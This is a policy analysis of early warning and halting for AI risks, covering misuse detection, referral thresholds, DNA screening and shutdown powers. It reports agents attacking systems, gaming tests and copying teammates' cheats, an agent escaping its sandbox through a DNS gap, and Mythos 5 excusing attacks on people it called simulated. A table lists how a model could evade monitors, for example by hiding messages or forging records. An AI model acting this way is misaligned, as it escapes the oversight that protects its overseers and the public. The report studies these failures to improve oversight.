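Tests of a model's behaviour should give earlier warning than any incident, since a lab can run them before deploying the model. AISI's follow-up to its July incident shows how hard the results can be to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the original test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

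AISI (2026) reports in a summary of the work that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model may not have believed this, or it may have believed it and attacked anyway. The second would be much more alarming, but the attack rate would be the same either way. The result also means that an overseer learns little by asking a model what it would do or what it thinks is right.

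Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have behaved well because they suspected they were being watched.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, a its attack rate in those runs, and b its attack rate in the others. The test then measures

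measured attack rate = r · a + (1 − r) · b

Suppose that a, the rate when the model suspects a test, is 2% and b, the rate when it doesn't, is 20%. If the model suspects a test in 20% of runs, its measured rate is 16.4%. A newer model with the same a and b that suspects a test in 80% of runs would have a measured rate of 5.6%, about two-thirds lower, even though it is no safer when it thinks the situation is real.

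Suspicion can also make a test exaggerate the danger. Mythos 5 seems to have used the idea that its targets were simulated as an excuse to attack them, which would make a higher than b. An overseer who does not know which effect is stronger cannot correct the result. Excluding runs where the model mentions a test would help somewhat, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. A model that attacks has shown that it will attack in at least some circumstances, and the July incidents show that a model can be wrong about whether its targets are real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat an attack as important evidence of a fault even if the model says it believed it was in a simulation. They also warn that invalid excuses make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept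 the excuse and fail to report the behaviour.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing one agent at a time can miss what happens when many work together. In the Hugging Face breach, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Other agents recognised the activity as hacking and refused to take part.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. In the first experiments, agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty. They could honestly accept a failing mark on that test or point out that it was broken, or they could cheat by writing code just to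 pass it, which the instructions forbade.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of four or sixteen with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, when the file was empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated.

Vaid traced this first increase not to the teams themselves but to one sentence in their instructions: code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, about six times the rate without it. Two labs that word their instructions differently could therefore report very different cheating rates for the same model.

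Other experiments showed that agents copied one another. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

If cheating spreads at rates like these, an overseer could have very little warning. If each agent could see the work of eight others chosen at random, 2% cheated at the start, and Vaid's two network rates applied in every round, about 15% of agents would initially have at least one cheating neighbour. The share that cheats would rise to 8% in the next round and 23% in the one after. If a round took an hour, a monthly test of single agents would miss the whole process. The July message board also grew quickly, with more than 50 agents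 joining within a few hours of the first message, according to Wijk and colleagues.

Cheating on a programming exercise is much milder than breaking into a company, and serious misconduct may spread more slowly. Some agents refused to join the July attack, which suggests that some would resist. They might even warn staff if a lab gave them a way to do so. OpenAI says it is training models to point out broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop. An overseer should welcome such reports but not rely on them, because the influence that leads some agents to cheat could also lead others to keep quiet.

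### Indicators and how a model could suppress them

Months before the breach, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argued that policymakers should ask what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. All three conditions were present in both OpenAI's and AISI's tests. In some of AISI's runs, an error made the task appear unsolvable to the agent unless it exceeded its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that error.

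Test conditions such as internet access, or a fifth of the tasks never having been solved, are useful leading indicators because the lab creates them, which makes them harder for a model to hide than its intentions. They produce many false alarms, since most hard tasks do not end in a break-in. They are therefore better for deciding which tests need closer monitoring than for deciding when to stop one.

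Behavioural indicators give more information about a particular model, and a lab has to measure them again for each one. In a separate study of cheating, AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. It concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a new model will behave like the last one.

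A capable model could also learn to disguise its behaviour, especially if training penalises it whenever a monitor flags its conduct. The model might then stop the conduct, or it might only stop writing about it. A lab should therefore keep some monitors out of training and compare their results with those of the monitors it trains against. If the two sets of results diverge, that would be a warning sign.

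At a joint lab, the overseer should receive the raw records for several indicators at once, and one named person should read them together. The staff who saw the message board in May, the team on call in June and the leaders who handled the July outage all worked for the same company, yet they did not combine what they knew. Doing so would be harder for staff seconded from several governments, with different clearances and different reasons to keep quiet.

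The warning times below come from the July breach where it provides one, and are otherwise rough estimates.

| Indicator | Warning time it might give | How a capable model could suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable tasks, long working times and open connections | Weeks or months, since the lab knows of them before a test begins | It could do little, unless AI agents also design the tests |
| More cheating and probing of computer systems during training | Weeks | Behave well wherever it expects monitoring |
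| Serious unauthorised messages between agents | About 60 days in the July breach, but perhaps hours next time | Hide messages in ordinary work |
| Attacks in tests before release | Months | Recognise the test and behave well |
| Written reasoning about breaking rules | More than a day, by OpenAI's estimate | Leave its intentions out, or give a plausible excuse |
| Unusual activity on the lab's network | 14 days in June, if staff had acted | Imitate normal traffic, or take over the monitoring tool |
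| False or missing entries in an agent's records | Hours to weeks | Forge them better, unless the lab keeps copies the model cannot reach |
| Reports from outside victims | None for the first victim, perhaps days for others | Conceal where the attack came from |

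## Catastrophic misuse: which warnings appear and who sees them

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so over a weekend. People who plan a mass attack usually need weeks or months to learn how, obtain materials and prepare, which leaves far more time for someone to raise an alarm. But no single organisation sees the whole plan. An AI company may see the questions, a supplier may see an order, and the police may have an old complaint from a neighbour, yet each may know too little to act.

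### Who holds each sign

The table follows a generic plot from beginning to end. It simplifies the law, which differs between countries.

| Stage | Possible sign | Who holds it | May they share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Threats, or a fixation on past attacks | Family, friends, social media and AI companies | Family can call the police at any time, companies usually only if life is at risk |
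| Questions to a model | Requests for help with an attack, repeated attempts to get round refusals | The AI company | Usually yes in an emergency, but it seldom has to |
| Acquiring materials | An order that does not fit the customer | Suppliers, banks | Yes, and some must |
| Preparation | Travel, rented premises, contact with accomplices | Landlords, police, intelligence services | Intelligence services may tell the police but rarely tell companies |
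| Attack | Failing systems, injuries, unusual illness | Infrastructure operators, hospitals, health authorities | Yes, and they often must |

Suppliers have clearer duties to report than AI companies do. In the European Union, for example, shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious sales of certain chemicals within 24 hours. Privacy law in Europe and North America generally allows an AI company to warn the authorities when someone's life is in danger, but rarely requires it to.

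When different observers each see only one warning sign, they can miss a plot even if they all reason well. Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, and each of three signs is 50 times as common among plotters as among other people. A company that saw one sign would put the chance of a plot at about one in 20,000 and would have little reason to call the police. Someone who saw all three would put it at about one in nine. The chance would be lower if an ordinary job explained all three signs, since a virologist may ask a model about a virus and then order DNA.

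Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers hold nearly all the early signs and have the least institutional incentive to report them. Sharing these signs among developers would help with only some plots. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign in the stress test, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect sharing would not have revealed it.

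Some plotters also divide their work among several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding groups that appeared to do this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information about threats. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers security flaws, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and dangerous capabilities, but how the companies use it is unclear. It is also unclear whether one company could use it to warn another about a worrying customer.

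### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

An AI company can sometimes detect a serious attack before its victims do. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented example. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

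The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they broke the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic noticed the activity because it went on for so long, not because of any single request. A filter that checked requests one at a time would probably have missed the campaign.

Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. It did not publish the date the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate the full response time.

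Ten days is a long time compared with the attack. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and two to six hours to extract a database. Human approvals added half an hour at most. Even at the slowest pace, the group could have repeated the two steps about 20 times in ten days, though the early bans presumably prevented many of those repeats.

Banning the accounts also could not undo the successful intrusions. In one case, Claude had created a hidden account that would let the intruders return, and Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams. Only the victims could shut those teams out, so the warning mattered more to them than the ban.

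The defenders were also lucky that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. They were lucky, too, that the group wanted information. If it had wanted to disable power stations, a handful of successful intrusions could have been catastrophic.

### The warning before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian police said she killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and a human reviewer had examined it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that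 staff discussed whether to contact Canadian authorities. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police about it until after the attack.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI at the time referred a user to the police only if it found "credible and imminent planning" of violence, and that reviewers had not seen that in the account. She added that the company had to protect the privacy of the vast majority of its users, who do nothing wrong.

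A referral would have given the police almost eight months to act, far longer than the warning time for most AI risks. Nobody can know whether they would have prevented the shooting. But a test of imminence is badly suited to early warning, because an attack eight months away is not imminent. The test makes more sense for deciding whether to send officers to someone's door that night.

The ban took away a tool, but it may also have made matters worse, because OpenAI could no longer see what the user was thinking unless she came back and the company recognised her. She did open a second account, and OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public. A company that bans someone for planning violence should therefore decide at the same time who else needs to know.

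OpenAI's criteria for referring accounts are now looser. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

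O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the shooting. If OpenAI was already using the looser criteria by then, it could have warned the police by applying them to accounts it had banned earlier. She did not mention any such review. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that the minister asked for one the following week, covering every message flagged in the past year. Any company that lowers its threshold should review its earlier cases without waiting for a request.

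OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. They pass a small number to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The risk must still be "imminent", so whether OpenAI tells the police depends heavily on how investigators interpret that word.

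*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced more changes in October. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may suspend an account after several such conversations. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their teenager's account over violence. A parent can act on a worry too vague for the police, but the alerts would not help with adults or with teenagers whose accounts are not linked.

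The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI in September, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. British Columbia is also suing, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). These cases give AI companies a reason to refer more people to the police, whether or not that is good policy, because bereaved families are more likely to sue than people the police briefly questioned.

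### How readily a company should call the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to an arrest or which countries received them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those numbers.

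OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. American law requires these reports and names one organisation to receive them, and software can recognise known images automatically. None of this applies to violent intent, so we should not expect similar numbers. But a legal duty and a single recipient seem to make large-scale reporting manageable.

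Police who already suspect someone can also ask an AI company for help, but such requests are few. OpenAI received ten emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the following six months.

A simple calculation favours referring people on fairly weak evidence. A referral does more good than harm if

p · s · H > (1 − p) · E

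where p is the chance that the user would carry out an attack, s is the chance that the police would prevent it, H is the harm of the attack, and E is the harm of referring an innocent person. Suppose that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral and that the police would prevent half the attacks they hear about. A company should then refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about one in 500. But at that threshold, the weakest cases would involve 499 innocent people for every attacker.

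A referral can do considerable harm to an innocent person. OpenAI linked to news of an arrest in Brazil as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The man arrested, a 36-year-old farmer, was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and he spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not the lawyer is right, a company that refers someone should send both sides of the conversation, since a reply can change what a message seems to mean.

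The calculation also leaves out how users respond to the policy. Suppose 100 dangerous people a year discuss their plans openly with a model, and the company refers 30% of them. If it starts referring 60%, but users learn of the change and only 40 of these people still speak openly, it will refer 24 instead of 30. It will also lose the chance to calm the others or direct them to help, and many harmless people will stop discussing their violent thoughts.

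Nobody has measured this effect for chatbots, but therapy offers some evidence. Many American states require therapists to warn people whom a patient threatens. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared states with and without this requirement and estimated that it raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients became less open or therapists avoided dangerous ones. This is a single study, and people may be more or less guarded with a chatbot than with a therapist. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always prevents more violence.

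CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that, to protect privacy, OpenAI does not automatically refer users who talk about harming themselves, but it does send threats to others to human reviewers. This separation makes it safer for suicidal users to ask for help, although some of them are also a danger to others.

When a threat is credible but not imminent, a company could send a short notice to a specialist team of police and mental health staff instead of to ordinary officers. The team could check whether a supplier, a school or another police force had also reported the person, and close the case if none had. This would combine some of the scattered warning signs without giving every agency access to everyone's conversations.

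Governments could also set the threshold. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canada to include chatbots in its planned law on online harms. A joint lab would need an agreed threshold more than most companies do, because its users would be spread across many police jurisdictions. Its members should name a contact in each country beforehand. They should also limit referrals to threats of serious violence, because otherwise a member government could use the lab to find its critics.

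### Open models have no central sentinel

All of these policies depend on a company being able to read what its users write. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, people can run it on their own computers, where nobody can flag a conversation, ban an account or call the police. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals. Some people use open models through a hosting company, which could monitor them, but a careful plotter would have no reason to use one.

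An overseer then has to rely on signs that appear before the release or outside the model. The earliest signs come from tests of dangerous abilities. These tests matter more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw an open model after release, and they have to account for users removing the safeguards. Before OpenAI released open models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that this version stayed below the company's "High" risk level. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a frontier model, but many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, over which California has little influence. Governments can test those models only after release, when the results can help defenders prepare but can't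 stop anyone from downloading the weights.

The delay between closed and open models gives a rough estimate of how long defenders have. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a delay of about one year. If a lab discovers a dangerous ability a month before it releases a closed model, a three-month delay would give defenders about four months before an open model could do the same. Withholding the closed model would not stop others from catching up. The average delay may not hold for a particular ability, and the warning helps only if the lab shares its finding.

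Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another way to detect attempts to make biological weapons. Suppliers can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that claims about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, do this voluntarily. The United States introduced a framework in 2024 under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but his administration missed the deadline. British guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

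In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past the screening software then in use. An update caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. A more basic weakness is that refusing an order doesn't automatically alert anyone. Suppliers are asked under American guidance to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but if a supplier only declines the order, the customer can try another supplier. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, which would alert the others when one refuses an order.

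Neither DNA screening nor disease surveillance would help against a cyberattack planned with an open model. The remaining warnings would come from the victims' own network monitoring, and the victims may have only minutes to respond.

Disease surveillance is the last warning of a biological attack, and it comes after the release. Hospitals and laboratories still do most of the surveillance. The United States also tests sewage in many places and samples from arriving air passengers who volunteer. Most sewage tests are for particular known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar one, but it is expensive, and governments have mainly tried it in pilot programmes. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which may slow the exchange of early reports.

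Better surveillance could still prevent a great deal of harm. If infections double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak at 100 infections gives about ten days' more warning than one that detects it at 1,000. If notification and the early response then took eight days, as the 7-1-7 target allows, the outbreak would grow to about 640 infections in the first case and 6,400 in the second.

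## Acting on an alarm before it is confirmed

An outbreak grows while officials wait for a laboratory to confirm it, and the overseer of an AI lab faces a similar problem with almost every warning sign. Waiting for stronger evidence adds to the response time, as the formula for detection delay showed, but acting on weak evidence means the lab will sometimes stop work unnecessarily. The strength of evidence needed to justify a halt depends on what would be lost by halting and how much harm it would prevent.

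### When a weak alarm justifies a halt

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for such decisions. A fruit grower who hears that frost is possible can pay to heat the orchard, and should do so if the chance of frost is greater than the cost of heating divided by the value of the fruit it would save. In general, it is worth acting if

p > C / L

where p is the probability of harm, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid. If a halt would work only half the time, L is half the total loss.

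Suppose that real danger arises at a lab on one day in 1,000. A monitor detects it 95% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, the lab can expect about one real alarm and ten false ones, so about 9% of alarms are real. If a halt costs $50 million and would avoid a loss of $100 billion when the danger is real, halting reduces the expected loss whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 0.05%. The actual chance is more than 170 times that. The lab should therefore halt at every alarm, even though it will halt for a false one three or four times a year.

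One real danger every 1,000 days is a pessimistic assumption, but with the same monitor and costs, halting remains worthwhile unless real dangers arise less often than about once every 520 years.

Staff will naturally want to check an alarm before they halt anything, but whether they should depends partly on how common real dangers are. Suppose a quick check dismisses 90% of false alarms but also 5% of real ones. It would save about $160 million a year in unnecessary halts but add about $1.7 billion a year in expected losses. If real dangers were 100 times rarer, the added losses would be only about $17 million, and the check would be worthwhile. A lab that does not know how common real dangers are can halt first and check during the halt, as long as a short halt costs little.

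### Obedience, rivals and guesswork

Staff who have seen several false halts may be slower to obey the next alarm. In the example, if a false halt made them one percentage point less likely to obey over the following year, the added risk would cost about $350 million, seven times the direct cost of the halt. Including this cost would raise the threshold to 0.4%, still well below 9%. The case for halting would be weaker if annoyed managers switched the monitor off altogether.

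Rivals may also gain while a lab is idle. A month's halt might give a rival the lead, though an hour's halt would give it almost nothing. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If a halt raised the chance that a less careful rival would cause a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss of $100 million would raise the cost of the halt from $50 million to $150 million.

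Labs could reduce this problem by slowing down together, but competition law may make that difficult. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

The probabilities and losses are also guesses. When the threshold is one in 2,000, an overseer can tell that a 9% chance exceeds it without a precise estimate. But a rule this permissive can justify almost any halt, because someone who wants one only has to imagine a larger loss. If the loss were $10 trillion, a chance of one in 200,000 would justify a halt. An overseer should therefore fix the loss figures and the list of warning signs in advance, and compare the number of false halts with the number it predicted. If it expected four a year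 and there were 20, it should improve the monitor or raise the threshold.

### Keeping options open

The cost-loss rule treats the decision as final, but a lab that halts can change its mind later. Arrow and Fisher considered a similar choice in 1974, whether to build on wild land. Wilderness can't be restored after it is built over, but land left alone can still be developed later. They showed that if people will learn more about the land's value, building now is justified only if its benefits exceed those of waiting by an additional amount, which reflects the value of deciding with better information. This holds even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

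The economist Claude Henry proved a related result the same year. Someone who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average before comparing the options will choose the irreversible one too often.

Suppose finishing a training run is worth $500 million but has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is $100 million, so a manager who can only finish or cancel should finish. The manager could instead spend $50 million to pause for a week and find out whether the danger is real. That would remove the $100 million expected loss, so pausing is worth $50 million more than carrying on.

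The benefit of a pause comes entirely from what people learn during it. If an investigation would reveal the danger only half the time, the pause would do as much harm as good on average. Whoever orders a halt should therefore say who will investigate and what they need to find out.

A training run is easy to pause because engineers regularly save its state. After a false alarm, they can restart from the last save, having lost some time and the use of expensive computers.

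Nuclear commanders faced a much harder choice when their warning systems failed. On 9 November 1979, American computers showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty chip produced more false warnings. On 26 September 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction.

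American forces took precautions during these false alarms. Fighter planes took off in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines in 1980. Commanders could reverse both steps once other sensors showed no missiles, but they could not have recalled a retaliatory missile strike. That strike would not have stopped missiles already in flight, and after a false alarm it would have started a war. When acting does more harm than the loss it avoids, C / L is greater than one and no probability is high enough to justify acting.

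Halting a training run, like starting the bombers' engines, can be reversed. Some other responses to an AI alarm are closer to a launch because they can do lasting harm, such as deleting the only copy of a model, attacking a suspected thief's computers or cutting off a service that hospitals depend on. An overseer should require much stronger evidence before taking any of those steps.

### Why people hesitate

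People may not order a halt even when one is clearly justified. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. In groups of three, someone reported it in only 38% of cases. If each of the three had been as likely to act as a student sitting alone, the figure would have been 98%. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one in ten reported it.

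The experiment had only eight groups of three, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is large. Latané and Darley thought each student looked to the others to judge whether the smoke was serious, and the others looked calm because they were doing the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, cites the experiment in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argues that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also lets people leave the building without feeling foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent for general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Experts would be able to dispute what each advance meant, and those who promised to worry once the signs were clear could not say which signs they meant.

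The response to the Hugging Face breach partly supports him. OpenAI paused some of its training because of the breach, but Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Governments, however, began to respond without waiting for everyone to agree. Less than two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentioned AI agents working to defeat companies' security protocols as background to the governor's actions.

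Lab managers can make it easier to act on an ambiguous sign by asking each person on call to write down a judgement before hearing anyone else's, and by letting any one of them order a halt. If three people would each recognise a real danger 75% of the time and judged independently, at least one would recognise it 98% of the time. But if each also had a 1% chance of ordering a mistaken halt on any given day, the lab would have about 11 false halts a year, instead of about four with only one of them on call. The group might have correctly dismissed some of those false alarms by talking them over. The on-call staff at OpenAI presumably thought they were doing that on 27 June, when they let the test continue.

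### OpenAI's pause and its 35-second halt

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI got around restrictions that cut it off from the internet. It contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours, about nine-tenths of the total response time, before someone stopped it by hand.

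OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new one. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the second pause in three months and reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. The company announced the pause about five days after the incident, so an overseer who relied on public statements would have missed the most urgent period.

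The earlier pause shows how a lab can resume work gradually. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face breach the company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then considered each type of work separately and gave safety research priority when moving work into more secure systems. That seems sensible, because researchers may need to run a halted model to find out what went wrong. For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped one form of training on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

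OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes a central system called Control Room that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room works in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on researchers to build a stop function into each program. The delay occurs because computers store their permission to run a model for a short time before checking it again. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research also stop producing output.

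The difference between 35 seconds and two and a half hours is large when many agents work at once. 日本時事新聞 mentions a team of 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on a famous mathematical problem. A team of that size could do 25,000 hours of work in two and a half hours, compared with about 97 hours in 35 seconds. A lab also has to be able to cut network connections, because stopping a model's output may not stop an ordinary program the model has already started.

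The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or an automatic rule gives the order. If staff take the full hour that OpenAI's August procedure allows for raising and checking the most serious alarms, Control Room accounts for about 1% of the response time. For a model that reaches the internet, OpenAI now expects its monitors to stop the work automatically. This removes the human decision but relies on the kind of mechanism that failed in September.

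### Who may order a halt

The times below are rough estimates and assume that each person or body already has the power to act.

| Who acts | Time to order a halt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | Seconds | It can fail, or react to a harmless fault |
| On-call staff | Minutes to an hour | They may explain the alarm away or fear blame |
| Safety officer | Minutes to hours | Managers may put pressure on the officer |
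| Regulator | Hours to days | It depends on the lab for information, and courts may delay it |
| Vote of member states | Days | Some members may gain from delay |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies' commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the right safeguards are in place. These commitments are less useful when an alarm is ambiguous, because the company bears the cost of stopping and can say that it has not yet confirmed the danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

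A state report that California Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November recommends letting officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system in an emergency, though legislators would still have to pass a law. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Newsom vetoed a similar proposal in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

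Officials could use this power only after learning of the danger, asking the company to act and concluding that it had refused. Under SB 53's reporting deadlines, a fast emergency could be over before officials heard of it, so the power would be of little use unless the state also required earlier reports.

The report also recommends requiring companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models. This requirement may do more good than the power to order a shutdown, because a company with a working plan can act before the state learns of a problem. A California Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft of SB 53 noted that the draft, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be technically able to shut a model down.

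A federal bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar role. CPO Magazine reports that developers who failed to shut down a rogue AI when required could be fined up to $20 million a day. A daily fine is too weak for the first hours of an emergency. If obeying would cost a lab $50 million and it expected to win the dispute within two days, it would save money by refusing.

The federal government has already intervened once at short notice, in June 2026, when it issued a directive to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the directive as further evidence that companies and officials need more stable rules.

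If a company refused to stop a model, officials might try to cut off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough. They think officials would most want a power cut for a moderately dangerous system on computers they can identify, but even then they would realistically have to go through the courts. Officials might also struggle to find the right computers, and backup generators could keep those computers running. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running when their grid connections failed. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

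*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of AI catastrophes could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency exists. The worry has some merit, because the cost-loss rule does recommend acting before anyone has confirmed an emergency. A government could misuse a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked or help a competitor. Limiting the power to reversible steps, and making each order expire unless someone other than the issuing official renews it, would reduce the temptation to misuse it without slowing the first response.

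### Inspections on suspicion

Member governments of a joint lab might also want to investigate an alarm for themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any member government demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, and the accused government has no right to refuse. It must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the area named in the request, so getting inside can take five days. The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless the two sides agree to extend it.

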